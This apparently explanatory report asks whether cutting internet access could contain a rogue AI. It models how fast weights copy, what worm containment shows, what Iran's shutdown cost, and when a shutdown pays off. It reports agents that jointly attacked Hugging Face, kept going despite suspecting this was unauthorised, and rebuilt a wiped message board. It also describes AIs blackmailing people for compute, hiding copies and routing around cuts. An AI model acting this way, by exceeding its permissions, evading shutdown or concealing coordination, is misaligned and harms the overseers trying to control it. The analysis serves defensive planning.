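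An AI could also get hardware through other people. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thinks an AI could persuade or blackmail people into buying computing power for it, according to Exame's *Por que não dá para simplesmente 'desligar a IA da tomada'* (2026). Such persuasion needs only text, so it would continue during a partial internet shutdown.

### How long it takes to send a model

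The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. There are eight bits in a byte, so for a file of S bytes and a connection carrying B bits per second:

time = 8S/B

Sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a speed available between well-connected data centres. It takes 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, an ordinary home broadband speed, and 93 days on a badly congested link that carries only 1 megabit per second.

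| What is sent | 10 gigabits per second | 100 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Model of 119 gigabytes | 95 seconds | 2.6 hours | 11 days |
| Model of 27 gigabytes | 22 seconds | 36 minutes | 2.5 days |
| Message of about 1,000 words (6 kilobytes) | Almost instant | Almost instant | 0.05 seconds |

The July swarm exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A 1-megabit-per-second connection could have carried all of them in under an hour if they averaged 6 kilobytes, or in about 16 hours if they averaged 100 kilobytes. Either is far less than the several days over which the agents exchanged them.

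Directing a large botnet takes more capacity, because the same instruction has to reach every device. Sending one kilobyte to each of two million devices, the size of the Kimwolf botnet, would take about four and a half hours at 1 megabit per second, but less than three minutes at 100 megabits per second. A degraded network therefore hinders copying far more than coordination.

An outbreak can die out if copying becomes slow enough, because in the earlier worm model the number of copies shrinks when owners remove them faster than they reproduce. If owners take ten days on average to find and remove a copy, and each copy has one connection for sending its weights, a one-terabyte model needs a connection faster than about 9 megabits per second to keep spreading. A 27-gigabyte model needs only about a quarter of a megabit per second, so a partial cut is a much better defence against large models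 than against small ones.

These limits don't apply inside a data centre, where machines exchange data over fast internal links. An AI with access to many machines at a large cloud site could keep copying itself there no matter how badly the internet was working.

### The case for disconnecting

Disconnection is worth attempting if the AI depends on its connections, the cut comes early enough, and people can use the time this gains them. How well these conditions hold depends on how far the AI has spread.

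| Premise | In one data centre | At several cloud companies | Copies in many countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI depends on connections | Yes, for everything it does outside the building | Yes, to coordinate between sites and reach new targets, but each site can keep running | Only to spread further and coordinate between sites |
| The cut comes early enough | Likely, if staff notice the problem, since one company can act | Possible, if the companies warn each other quickly | Probably not, since copies are already running in many places |
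| People can use the time | Yes, because staff can search machines they control | Yes, if the companies compare findings | Only if owners in every country search too, mostly without the internet |

The first premise has some support even for very capable systems. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that a superintelligent AI would still be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics. It could not, for example, send a terabyte over a 1-megabit connection in an hour. It might be able to send a smaller model, but that model would probably be less capable.

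Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University gives the most detailed account of these dependencies in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). The paper identifies five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. But the AI could survive in one region with only some of these. Losing the network could therefore end its worldwide operation but leave copies running in individual data centres.

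How much an agent depends on the network also varies with its design. Nguyen, the Florida law professor, separates the model from the "harness", the program that directs it and keeps its memory. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* he estimates that a harness may need only 20 to 30 lines of code and could run almost anywhere, often across several computers. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop it.

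A near-total internet cut would disable an agent whose harness relied on a model in a distant data centre, because the harness can do nothing without a model. An agent whose model was on the same machine or local network could keep running. Nguyen's guarantee therefore holds only for agents that use remote models. A company that knows its model is being misused can also stop these agents by closing the account, but only until the harness switches to another company's model.

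### How early the cut would have to come

Gruetzemacher describes a short window just after a capable AI escapes, when it still depends on hardware that people can identify and has not yet built backups elsewhere. An AI in a single data centre would be in this window, while one spread across several clouds might be near the end of it.

Research on worms gives a better idea of how quickly people would have to act. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated attempts to contain worms like Code Red. They assumed 360,000 vulnerable computers and a worm that tried ten random internet addresses per second from each computer it infected. They counted a defence as completely effective if, in at least 95% of outbreaks, no more than 1% of the vulnerable computers were infected after 24 hours.

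They compared two defences:

- **Blacklisting** blocks all traffic from each computer that defenders know to be infected. To contain the worm, defenders had to block each one within 20 minutes of its infection.
- **Content filtering** blocks any traffic that contains the worm's code, whoever sends it. Defenders had two hours, because identifying the worm once was enough to block every copy.

The 20-minute limit follows from how fast the worm found victims. There are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses in the older address system. An infected computer therefore took this long on average to find another vulnerable one:

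2^32 / (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,190 seconds, or about 20 minutes

An outbreak dies out if defenders block each infected computer before it infects, on average, one other. Faster worms left defenders much less time. When a worm made 100 infection attempts per second, defenders had to respond within 3 minutes by blacklisting or 18 minutes by filtering to keep infections to 10%. At 1,000 attempts per second, even filtering had to start within about 2 minutes.

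By the same reasoning, defenders would have more time against the Toronto worm. It doubled daily, which implies that each infected machine infected another about every 35 hours. Isolating machines faster than that would stop the worm, but the July agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for longer, about 60 hours. Defenders would have much less time if agents could find suitable servers as easily as they did in the tests by Air and colleagues, where each replication took 30 to 60 minutes.

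AI agents also weaken content filtering, the better defence, which works when every copy of a worm sends the same data. Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm kept changing its code, defenders might need a separate filter for each infected computer, in which case filtering would do no better than blacklisting. The Toronto worm planned a separate attack on each machine, so a single filter might not have recognised it. Disconnection avoids this problem by blocking all traffic, harmless or not.

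The share of networks that filter traffic matters as much as how quickly they react. In simulations using a July 2001 map of 11,582 networks, filtering by the 40 largest internet providers kept the Code Red worm to less than 5% of vulnerable computers, given a two-hour reaction time. Filtering at the edges of customer networks worked less well because it did not stop traffic passing between other networks. Even when 75% of networks filtered this way, the worm reached over a quarter of vulnerable computers.

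Filtering by the 100 largest providers was not enough to contain a worm making 100 infection attempts per second. Those providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks with vulnerable computers, but infected machines made so many attempts that some got through on the remaining 0.3%. At least 18% of the vulnerable computers could still become infected within a day, even if the providers reacted in less than a second.

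A near-total shutdown could leave a similarly small share of connections working. An AI with a terabyte of weights would spread through them less easily than a tiny worm, particularly if the connections were slow, but it could still send instructions. The 100 largest providers would probably also cover fewer paths today, since companies such as Google now connect directly to many smaller networks.

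### What people could do with the time

Disconnection helps only if people make their systems safer before the network returns, for example by finding compromised machines, changing stolen passwords and fixing the flaws that let the agents in. Moore and colleagues measured outcomes after 24 hours because they considered that the shortest time in which highly motivated specialists could develop and distribute a remedy. During the real Code Red outbreak, however, most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw, and thousands of computers were still vulnerable after six weeks.

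A shutdown could slow the removal of the AI, because owners usually download patches over the internet and security teams use it to share findings. Vermeer notes that people would have to coordinate the removal without the internet. If the AI were in one data centre, this would be a minor problem, because staff in the building control the machines. Several cloud companies could probably coordinate by telephone if the phone network still worked. If there were copies in many countries, thousands of owners would need instructions and software they could not easily receive.

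Gruetzemacher argues that credible containment plans could also deter an AI from attempting a takeover by making the attempt riskier. This would only work on an AI that plans far ahead and considers how humans would respond. The July agents were trying to pass a test, so a plan to disconnect them would probably not have deterred them unless it changed how well they expected to do.

### Why a capable system might survive

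A capable AI might not need the domain name system, which Vermeer's RAND paper calls a solution to a human problem, and might find its own routes between networks. Some private cables and satellite links would also remain.

Misra told CBS News that the internet's design makes it resilient whether the attacker is a person or a model. But that design also doesn't distinguish between a person's traffic and a model's. The redundancy that would make the internet hard for an AI to take over would also help an AI's messages get around a partial disconnection.

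Turning off machines one at a time has a similar weakness. Axios notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one would not stop them. Coxon imagines an AI with 10,000 cooperating copies, half of which people unplug while the rest keep multiplying. If the number of copies doubled every day, the AI would replace the lost half in a day. But 10,000 copies of a leading model would need a huge number of chips, and Coxon does not account for the difficulty of getting them.

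Yudkowsky and Soares expect a smarter-than-human AI to be ready before anyone tries to disconnect it. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, they suggest that it might find refuge in a data centre in a rogue state, or work out how to run smaller copies on stolen computers. They say it would understand both its own weaknesses and people's better than people do. They also object that AI companies have seen their models plan to steal their own weights and dismissed each case as incompetent or a product of artificial test conditions.

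The argument is persuasive if an AI can do all this and hide its intentions well enough. The agents in the 2026 incidents could not. In July, they discussed their plans in written reasoning that OpenAI could have monitored. But a human attacker could make the same preparations for a less capable AI by renting servers in several countries before the attack began.

Disconnection could also help contain an AI running in a data centre in an uncooperative country. Other governments could not switch off the machines without force, but they could cut their own links to the country and ask its neighbours to do the same. The AI would keep running and might still do harm locally, and it could reach other countries through any neighbour that refused.

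Oliver Sourbut has looked at the problem more generally. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay he wrote after British foreign ministry officials asked him that question, describes six properties that make a system hard to switch off:

- **Speed:** it becomes powerful before people can react.
- **Imperceptibility:** people do not notice its power or the harm it could do.
- **Robustness:** it has no single point of failure.
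- **Dependence:** switching it off would damage things that people value.
- **Defence:** it can resist or deter attempts to stop it.
- **Expansion:** it copies itself or keeps growing.

Enough of any one of these may be sufficient. Disconnection mainly limits expansion by cutting copies off from new hardware. It can also weaken a robust system whose parts rely on each other, but engineers already design large online services to keep working when some machines lose power or connections. Disconnection doesn't help people notice a danger.

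Disconnecting a system is harder to order when people depend on it. Sourbut asks who the "we" in the question is, since people who rely on a system have a reason to oppose switching it off. He expects this opposition to cause trouble sooner than an AI's own defences, and thinks emotional attachment to AI systems could matter as much as economic reliance on them. An internet shutdown would provoke much wider opposition, because it would also affect people who had never used the AI.

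### Reconnecting safely

Even when disconnection works, the AI may still be running or able to restart. Gruetzemacher therefore treats neutralisation as a separate step that has to follow containment. He argues that restoring the network without neutralising the AI would bring back the conditions that existed before the cut.

Suppose an AI has 1,000 copies when the cut begins, and responders remove 90% of them before reconnecting. If the remaining 100 double every day, there will be 1,000 again in just over three days. If only one copy is left, getting back to 1,000 at the same rate will take about ten days.

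Removing copies therefore gains little time on its own. The remaining copies may die out if owners also fix the flaws the AI was using, or find new copies much faster than before. These measures might be enough against a worm with only one way in. Relying on them would be riskier against agents that can find new flaws, since nobody would know how fast those agents could spread after reconnection. A hostile AI might also have hidden copies that responders missed.

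OpenAI had a small-scale version of this problem in July. OpenAI says that when it rebuilt the shared software store its agents had misused, it also wiped their message board. It then restarted the hacking tests, and by 8 July agents had created another board, because the rebuild had not removed what led them to make one.

The difficulty of neutralisation depends on why people lost control. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental incidents from those in which an AI is resisting. In an accidental incident, AI systems at different companies might react to each other so quickly that they exhaust some shared resource before anyone can intervene. Separating them ends the reaction, much as a trading halt interrupts a stock market crash. Neutralisation might then only require disabling the channel they used to coordinate. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic circuit breakers suit these cases, because people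 can reset them quickly.

If an AI resists, Gruetzemacher would have responders first isolate particular systems, then disrupt networks, and finally shut down infrastructure, with more senior officials authorising each step. Responders would keep every measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. They might restart computers in a restricted "safe mode" and check them before allowing normal use.

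He would also use Vermeer's proposed AI hunters at this stage rather than in the initial emergency, because they could not cut off a rogue AI's infrastructure as quickly as a network or power shutdown could. They would have more time to search while the AI was contained. But someone would first have to build them, and they might need nearly as much freedom as the AI they were hunting.

The surest option is to leave the affected equipment disconnected or replace it. Gruetzemacher thinks replacing network and computing equipment could give almost complete confidence that the AI was gone, but that people would be unlikely to do it unless the damage had been close to existential. The expense might be bearable for a single data centre. If there were copies in many countries, no government could order all the necessary replacements alone, and if the AI stayed quiet, people would have good reason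 to believe it was safe to reconnect.

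## What a shutdown would cost and when it would be worth it

The longer responders keep the network off to look for surviving copies, the more the shutdown harms everyone else. Banks, factories, traffic control, emergency services and armed forces all use the internet. Vermeer expects that cutting it off without preparation would cause massive economic harm, though he gives no figure. He says the harm to people would depend on which services failed and for how long.

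### What would fail first

No large modern economy has lost both its domestic and foreign internet connections for a month, so predictions about the later stages of a shutdown are guesswork. The table assumes a near-total cut that includes mobile data but leaves the electricity on. Effects marked "observed" have happened in a real outage, though not always such a widespread one. The rest are inferences from how each service works.

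| Service | First hour | First day | First week | First month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Many card payments fail (observed) | Some businesses close (observed) | Cash runs short | Late wages and layoffs (observed) |
| Hospitals | Staff lose online records | Non-urgent treatment stops (observed) | Staff order supplies by hand | Some medicines run out |
| Food | Little change | Online orders stop | Gaps appear on shelves | Serious shortages, worst where food is imported |
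| Power | Supply continues | Engineers travel to sites they normally control remotely | Repairs take longer | Blackouts become more likely |
| Water | Supply continues | Staff check pumps in person | Repairs take longer | Treatment chemicals may run short |
| Emergency calls | Some calls fail (observed) | Dispatchers fall back on radio and paper | Response times stay longer | Service depends on fuel and power |

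Payments fail early in a shutdown because a card terminal normally needs the customer's bank to approve a purchase. In July 2022 a fault at the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers for up to about a day. Debit card payments stopped across the country, and some people could not reach the emergency number. Cash would help only for a while, since cash machines need a connection too. A cable failure in Arizona some years before the pandemic caused an outage of about six hours. Businesses that relied on the cable closed and sent their staff home, according to Allconnect, a site that compares internet providers.

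The hospital entry is based on the CrowdStrike outage, which crashed computers but left the network working. A hospital with working computers and no network might do better if it stores its records on site.

Power and water would probably last longer. Grid operators often control important equipment over private links, and many pumps can run under local control. But faults would accumulate, because engineers would hear about them later and have more trouble ordering parts. Gruetzemacher considers electricity the most dangerous service to lose, and says natural gas could be especially vulnerable in cold countries in winter.

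The effect on food supply is harder to judge. Shops hold limited stock and reorder by computer, so shelves could empty while farms and lorries were still working. Gruetzemacher thinks a disruption lasting days could cause anything from severe supply shocks to a complete collapse of supply chains, and notes that nothing similar has happened before. People would also improvise. For example, a government could send lorries to supermarkets without waiting for orders, and shopkeepers could keep accounts on paper. The outcome after a month might be a deep recession or widespread hunger, and existing evidence does little to narrow that range.

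### What Iran's shutdown cost

The best evidence on long shutdowns comes from Iran. It cut off the global internet when war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, and kept it off for 88 days. Connectivity fell to about 1% of its pre-war level, according to VOA's *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country* (2026).

Several groups have estimated the losses. The monitoring organisation NetBlocks models them from public economic data and calls its results "rough estimates" in its *Cost of Shutdown Tool*. Factnameh's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) uses a simpler method, multiplying Iran's output of about $1,016 million a day by the digital economy's official share of 4% to get about $41 million a day. Factnameh also reports figures from the communications ministry and from Afshin Kolahi, who heads a commission at Iran's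 Chamber of Commerce. The Iran Blockchain Association used field data and interviews with executives, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's digital economy loses up to IRR7 quadrillion in 70 days* (2026). The 88-day totals appear in Iran International's *اینترنت، معیشت و میلیاردها دلار زیان؛ روایت ۸۸ روز خاموشی*.

| Estimate by | Method | Loss per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetBlocks | Model using public economic data | About $37 million | $3.29 billion over 88 days |
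| Factnameh | Digital share of national output | About $41 million | Over $2.5 billion for 66 days in two shutdowns |
| Communications ministry | Not published | $32–38 million, depending on the exchange rate | None given |
| Kolahi, direct losses | Not published | $30–40 million | None given |
| Kolahi, with indirect losses | Not published | $70–80 million | $6.2–7.0 billion over 88 days |
| Iran Blockchain Association | Field data and interviews | $24–55 million | $1.66–3.88 billion over about 70 days |

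The direct estimates agree quite well, but this is partly because several of them measure much the same thing, the size of Iran's digital economy. Factnameh assumes that a shutdown stops all of this activity and nothing else. Some digital activity continued on Iran's domestic network, while businesses outside the digital economy also lost money. One advertising executive estimated that over 90% of online publishers had lost at least 70% of their revenue. Factnameh concludes that nobody can calculate the indirect losses accurately with the information available.

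NetBlocks' model also appears to assign the same cost to every day of a shutdown. Its estimate was $1.8 billion after 48 days, the same daily rate as for the full 88. Fox News' *Iran bleeds $1.56M every hour from internet blackout restrictions amid economic crisis* (2026) reports that an analyst who used the tool for Iran's January shutdown also got $37.4 million a day. Yet the Iranian government has acknowledged that many online businesses could not survive more than three weeks offline. If a firm closes in the fourth week, its owner and staff keep losing money after the connection returns, so the real losses probably grew faster than the number of days.

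Accounts from inside the country fit this pattern. By day 48, employers were laying people off and paying salaries late, and one resident thought at least half of shops had closed, according to Iran International's *Iran halts petrochemical exports to supply domestic market*. The war and high inflation must have caused some of this. Reconnection was slow and incomplete. The president ordered it on 26 May, but a court halted the order, and users later complained of poor service.

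### Why these losses don't scale up to the world

NetBlocks' figure is about 3.7% of Iran's daily output. World output is roughly $300 billion a day, so the same share would be $11 billion. Scaling up Kolahi's highest figure the same way would give $24 billion. Government Technology's *How much would it cost worldwide to lose the Internet* (2023) reports that the security firm AtlasVPN used NetBlocks' tool to estimate that a day offline worldwide would cost $43 billion. All three figures are probably far too low for a complete shutdown lasting more than a few days.

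One reason is that Iran's shutdown was never total. Payande (2026) writes in *The price of access* that the internet was cut, but "not entirely, and not for all". A slow domestic network kept a few basic services running (SBS, 2026), and in April the authorities began selling wider access to selected businesses. A shutdown meant to contain AI agents would have to cut the domestic network too.

The rest of the world also stayed online. Foreign suppliers could still make medicines, load ships and settle payments among themselves, even if dealing with Iran had become difficult. If every country disconnected together, none could rely on working systems elsewhere. Iranian firms had also lived through earlier shutdowns, whereas a Dutch port or an American hospital has had little reason to practise for one.

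NetBlocks' method also has limits. Its tool builds partly on a 2016 study by the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. That study used 81 real events to assess short shutdowns, according to Advocacy Assembly's *Unveiling the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*. Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024), three Internet Society researchers, warn that broad estimates based on national output may be misleading. They propose a statistical method that accounts for differences between regions and types of shutdown.

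Worldwide totals for real shutdowns are no better as a guide. *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, by Top10VPN, a site that reviews tools for avoiding censorship, estimates that year's cost at $19.7 billion across 28 countries. Nearly half the hours it counted were social media blocks, which people can often get around.

Some errors make the estimates too high. A customer who can't buy a washing machine during a short outage may buy it the following week, so the outage can cost less than the sales it interrupts. But someone who needs an ambulance can't wait, and none of these estimates includes deaths.

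### What defenders would lose

A shutdown also takes away tools that people need to fight the AI. Rogers' staff relied on the company's own network to communicate, so when it failed in 2022 they struggled to organise the repair, and the company had to give them competitors' SIM cards. Facebook had a similar problem in October 2021, when a faulty maintenance command disconnected its data centres for about six hours. Engineers could not log in remotely, many of their internal tools had stopped working, and security checks delayed the staff who went to the data centres. Both companies had only their own networks to repair, and everyone else's still worked.

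Suppliers would also have no quick way to deliver patches. Couriers could carry them on storage drives, but each owner would have to check that the drive was genuine and clean. Remote access matters most to small organisations. If a technician who looks after 40 sites from one office could visit only four a day, a job that takes an afternoon remotely would take two weeks in person.

Defenders would also lose AI tools that run in distant data centres, while an attacker with a model on a captured server would keep its own. Hugging Face first noticed the July intrusion with the help of an AI system. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that if a model became unavailable, the work that depends on it could be disrupted overnight. He was discussing kill switches for AI, but an internet shutdown would have the same effect on anyone who uses a model remotely. Organisations that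 run a downloaded model on their own machines would avoid this disruption.

These losses can decide whether a shutdown works. In the earlier worm example, copies spread at a rate β of about 0.7 per day and owners removed them at a rate γ of 0.1. If a shutdown reduces β by 90%, to 0.07, β falls below γ and the outbreak dies out. But if owners take twice as long to remove each copy because they have lost their tools, γ falls to 0.05, below β, and the AI keeps spreading slowly.

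### A rule for deciding

A shutdown is worth ordering when the loss it can be expected to avert is greater than its cost:

p × L × r > C

Here p is the probability that the threat is real, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss the shutdown would avert, and C is the shutdown's cost. A weaker defence lowers r. Solving the formula for p gives C/(L × r), the lowest probability that justifies acting.

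Assume that L is $20 trillion. The table shows the threshold for two assumed costs.

| Share of loss averted (r) | Threshold if C is $1 trillion | Threshold if C is $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 25% |
| 30% | 17% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | Never worth it |
| 5% | 100% | Never worth it |

If a shutdown costs $1 trillion and averts 30% of the loss, it is worth ordering when the threat is at least 17% likely to be real. If it averts only 5%, it is worth ordering only when the threat is certain. So arguing over whether the danger is real may matter less than arguing over whether disconnection would work. A cost of $1 trillion equals about 23 days of shutdown at AtlasVPN's rate, or a little over three days of world output.

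Gruetzemacher proposes a similar test, in which the damage from an incident must reach roughly the level that the containment measures would cause. This is easier to apply, because officials can see damage but have to guess at p and r. But a shutdown can't undo damage already done. If an attack has cost $1 trillion and is nearly over, disconnecting would only add to the losses. An attack that has cost very little so far may still be worth stopping if it is spreading quickly.

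The cost also depends on how long the shutdown lasts, and Gruetzemacher warns that it could rise significantly if removing the AI takes a long time. Officials should therefore apply the rule again each day, comparing the cost of one more day with the harm it would prevent, and disregarding money already lost.

### When extinction is possible

Some people would accept enormous costs because they think an AI could kill everyone. If L is eight billion lives valued at an assumed $1 million each, it comes to $8,000 trillion. A shutdown that costs $1 trillion and averts only 5% of that loss is worth ordering once the probability of the loss reaches 0.25%. Counting future generations would lower the threshold further, until almost any alarm would justify a shutdown.

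Gruetzemacher would accept catastrophic collateral damage, including the loss of electricity and factories, but only to stop an AI that is about to disempower humanity. He would require very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level, though he admits that such evidence may not arrive quickly. He would also prepare food supplies, medicines and backup power in advance to reduce the damage. Leaders who expected people to survive a shutdown would be more willing to order one.

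A huge L alone should not decide whether to shut down the internet. A shutdown would kill people too. If it caused ten million deaths, valued at the same $1 million each, C would rise from $1 trillion to $11 trillion and the threshold from 0.25% to about 2.8%. A high L and a high r are also unlikely to occur together, because an AI able to kill everyone would probably have prepared for disconnection.

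The shutdown might itself make extinction more likely, for example by leaving people too disorganised to resist. If it raises the chance of extinction by q, the comparison is between p × r and q, and money hardly matters. With p at 1% and r at 5%, a q of one in 2,000 would cancel the benefit.

Vermeer says that before using nuclear pulses, people would have to be sure "the cure was not worse than the disease". His test is whether the measure would hurt the AI's ability to reach its aims more than it hurt people's ability to keep responding. The same test applies to an internet shutdown, although the physical damage would be far smaller and easier to reverse.

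Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, has concluded that his country's shutdowns failed. Kleine Zeitung's *Iranischer Vizepräsident erklärt Internetsperren für gescheitert* reports that he compared the internet to a motorway and asked whether, when one driver breaks the law, the authorities should close the whole road or go after that vehicle. Aref was talking about controlling people, who had used software to get around the restrictions, so his verdict is only indirect evidence about AI. His comparison also assumes that someone can find the vehicle, but it fits the many cases in which responders know which servers are dangerous.

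A failed shutdown could also tempt a government to take a more harmful step, such as cutting off electricity. In September 2026 an Iranian deputy minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if satellite internet spread widely, the state would have to cut off electricity instead in a crisis (Digital Impact Lab, 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*). Officials facing an AI that used satellite links might reason the same way. Cutting off electricity would raise C sharply, so they would need a much higher p or r to justify continuing.

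### False alarms and the price of waiting

At a threshold of 17%, five out of six shutdowns would be responses to threats that were not real. Under the rule, this is acceptable because the sixth would avert $6 trillion in losses, enough to pay for all six. But people would lose patience long before six shutdowns. Network operators who had disconnected for nothing twice might refuse the third time, which would lower r even if that threat was real.

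When a threat is rare, even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. If one serious incident in 1,000 is a genuine AI takeover attempt, and a system detects 95% of real attempts but also reacts to 1% of other incidents, then an alarm has only about a 9% chance of being real, because the other incidents are so much more common. If a second, equally accurate system with independent errors also raised an alarm, the chance would rise to about 90%.

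Checking takes time, and the shutdown may work less well by the end of it. Keep C at $1 trillion and L at $20 trillion, and suppose that p is 20% and that acting now would avert 60% of the loss. The expected benefit of acting now, after subtracting the cost, is:

0.2 × 20 × 0.6 − 1 = $1.4 trillion

If officials wait a day and learn for certain whether the threat is real, they pay for a shutdown only if they need one. The expected benefit of waiting, in trillions of dollars, is 0.2 × (20r − 1), where r is the share of the damage they can still avert the next day. Waiting is better if r stays above 40%. If r drops to 20%, waiting is worth only $0.6 trillion, so acting on weak evidence is better.

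Whether r falls that fast depends mainly on how quickly the AI is spreading. If the number of machines it controls doubles every six hours, officials should probably act at once. If the number doubles once a day, as it did with the Toronto worm, a day's investigation would probably be worth the delay. But a day is rarely enough to be certain, and even tracing the July agents to OpenAI took a week.

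### Attackers who want a shutdown

An attacker who provoked a shutdown by imitating a rogue AI could cause $1 trillion of damage without breaking anything important. A hostile state with a self-contained national network might suffer less from the shutdown than its rivals. An attacker already inside the systems of a hospital or power company might also want a shutdown because it would cut those organisations off from outside help.

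Attempts to provoke a shutdown with fake evidence make every alarm less reliable. If fakes raise the false alarm rate in the example from 1% to 5%, the probability that a single alarm is real falls from 9% to about 2%. Officials should therefore give most weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as a working copy of the model on a captured server, and little to messages in which an AI announces its plans.

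Automatic shutdowns are the easiest to provoke. Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures because a false positive would do so much harm. But he also wants breakers to disconnect by default if someone tampers with them. That stops an AI from disabling the breaker, but it also lets anyone cause a shutdown by tampering with it. The tradeoff is worthwhile for one company's test servers, because the company loses little from a mistaken shutdown, but on a national network the same design would let an attacker cause a nationwide shutdown.

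Keeping the threshold secret would help only partly. An attacker who doesn't know what evidence officials require will find it harder to fake that evidence. But the deterrence Gruetzemacher hopes for requires the AI to know that a plan exists. Officials could keep the exact conditions secret while announcing that they are able to disconnect. The thousands of network staff who would have to carry out the order would still need to know how to recognise a genuine one.

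## Smaller cuts prepared in advance

A general shutdown mostly harms people whose computers aren't involved in the attack. A smaller cut spares many of them, but it takes preparation, because staff can't easily work out during an attack which connections to cut and what will still run without them. The possible cuts range from one part of an office network to AI chips around the world.

| Cut | What it protects | What it costs | How it fails |
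|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation inside an organisation | Parts of the network the intruder has not reached | Extra equipment and slower work between segments | An account that works in several segments lets the intruder through |
| Physical separation of critical equipment | Pumps, turbines and other machinery | Remote control and quick updates | People carry data or equipment across the gap |
| Disconnecting one data centre | Everyone outside the building | Services for all its customers, unless copies run elsewhere | The AI has already copied itself to another site |
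| Separating national networks | People in other countries | Trade and services that cross the border | Copies are already running on both sides |
| Chips that need continuing authorisation | Anyone threatened by an AI running on those chips | New hardware, and dependence on whoever authorises it | Older chips still run, or someone steals the authorisation key |

### Dividing networks and separating equipment

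Suppose a company splits 1,000 computers into 20 segments of 50, and an intruder in one segment has a 10% chance of getting into each of the others. The intruder then reaches about 145 computers on average instead of 1,000 (50 + 0.1 × 950). With ten independent attempts at each barrier, the average rises to about 670. Both figures would be higher if the intruder could also use each captured segment to attack the next. Segmentation therefore mainly delays intruders and produces failed attempts that defenders can notice, so it helps much less if nobody is monitoring the network.

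An air gap is a physical separation that leaves no network connection between critical equipment and everything else. Few operators can work like that all the time, so governments are asking them to prepare to do it in a crisis. In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate says operators of essential services should be able to isolate vital operational technology for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild it quickly.

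The agency published more detailed advice on isolation with CISA and other partners in July 2026. According to WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), operators first identify their vital systems and most important customers, then sort their networks by how critical and trustworthy they are, which shows them where to disconnect. A water company might isolate its pumps and treatment controls but leave its billing system online.

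US operators are not required to follow CISA's guidance on these measures, according to *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The guidance also tells operators to assume that attackers may already have a foothold in their equipment. Isolation would then leave the intruder inside, so operators also need to be able to rebuild their systems.

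Air gaps can fail because people still have to move updates, data and spare parts across them. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, crossed an air gap to reach equipment at an Iranian nuclear site. But an air gap makes an AI attack harder, because malicious code that crosses it can no longer receive instructions from a model outside, and a pump controller is far too weak to run a capable model.

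### One data centre or one country

Cutting off a single data centre is technically simple if its staff know every outside connection and who may order the cut. Customers lose less if copies of important services run elsewhere. A developer can also remove the connection before anything goes wrong, as Anthropic did when it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Gruetzemacher doubts that many incidents would involve just two or three data centres. He expects that an AI that can't be contained at one site would probably be running or coordinating across many. If he is right, repeating a one-building plan a few times wouldn't be enough, and responders would need agreements with many operators in advance.

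Separating national networks makes sense when most of the dangerous machines are in one country. Iran's gateways show that it is possible, though costly. Separation would not affect copies of the AI already in other countries. Building such gateways in a country that lacks them would also give every later government a tool for censorship, even if nobody ever makes the cut.

### Three classes of response

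In May 2026 Gruetzemacher proposed matching the size of the cut to the severity of the incident. Class 0 measures affect at most a single facility. Class 1 measures significantly restrict critical infrastructure, and Class 2 measures shut down large parts of it. He also varies the response within each class according to whether the incident is an accident or involves an AI that resists.

| Class | Accidental loss of control | AI that resists |
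|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic off switches, sandboxes and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI built to counter it |
| 1 | Emergency shutdown orders, separation of national networks, emergency controls on compute | Splitting or shutting down networks, cutting off compute, international response |
| 2 | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of cross-border infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

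Gruetzemacher's scheme depends on knowing which kind of incident is under way, because he would use automatic circuit breakers for accidents but escalate step by step against an AI that resists. He acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell the two apart. The July agents would have been hard to classify. They planned an attack together and carried on when they suspected it was unauthorised, but they were trying to pass a test. Responders could avoid some of this difficulty by starting with Class 0 measures from both columns, which do little harm if they prove unnecessary.

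Class 1 measures have a different weakness. They work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and a swarm spread across home devices might not. The Class 2 entry for accidents also fits awkwardly with his view that automatic breakers are generally too risky for the most drastic measures. Officials would presumably have to order those shutdowns themselves, which would lose much of a breaker's speed.

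### Market halts and reactor shutdowns

Gruetzemacher thinks organisations could install circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, because stock markets, power grids and nuclear plants already use them. The comparison works well for a single AI company and much less well for a national network.

US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, they close for the day. Everyone can see the index, a few exchanges can stop trading, and the shares still exist when it resumes. The exchanges halted trading this way four times in March 2020, and it resumed each time.

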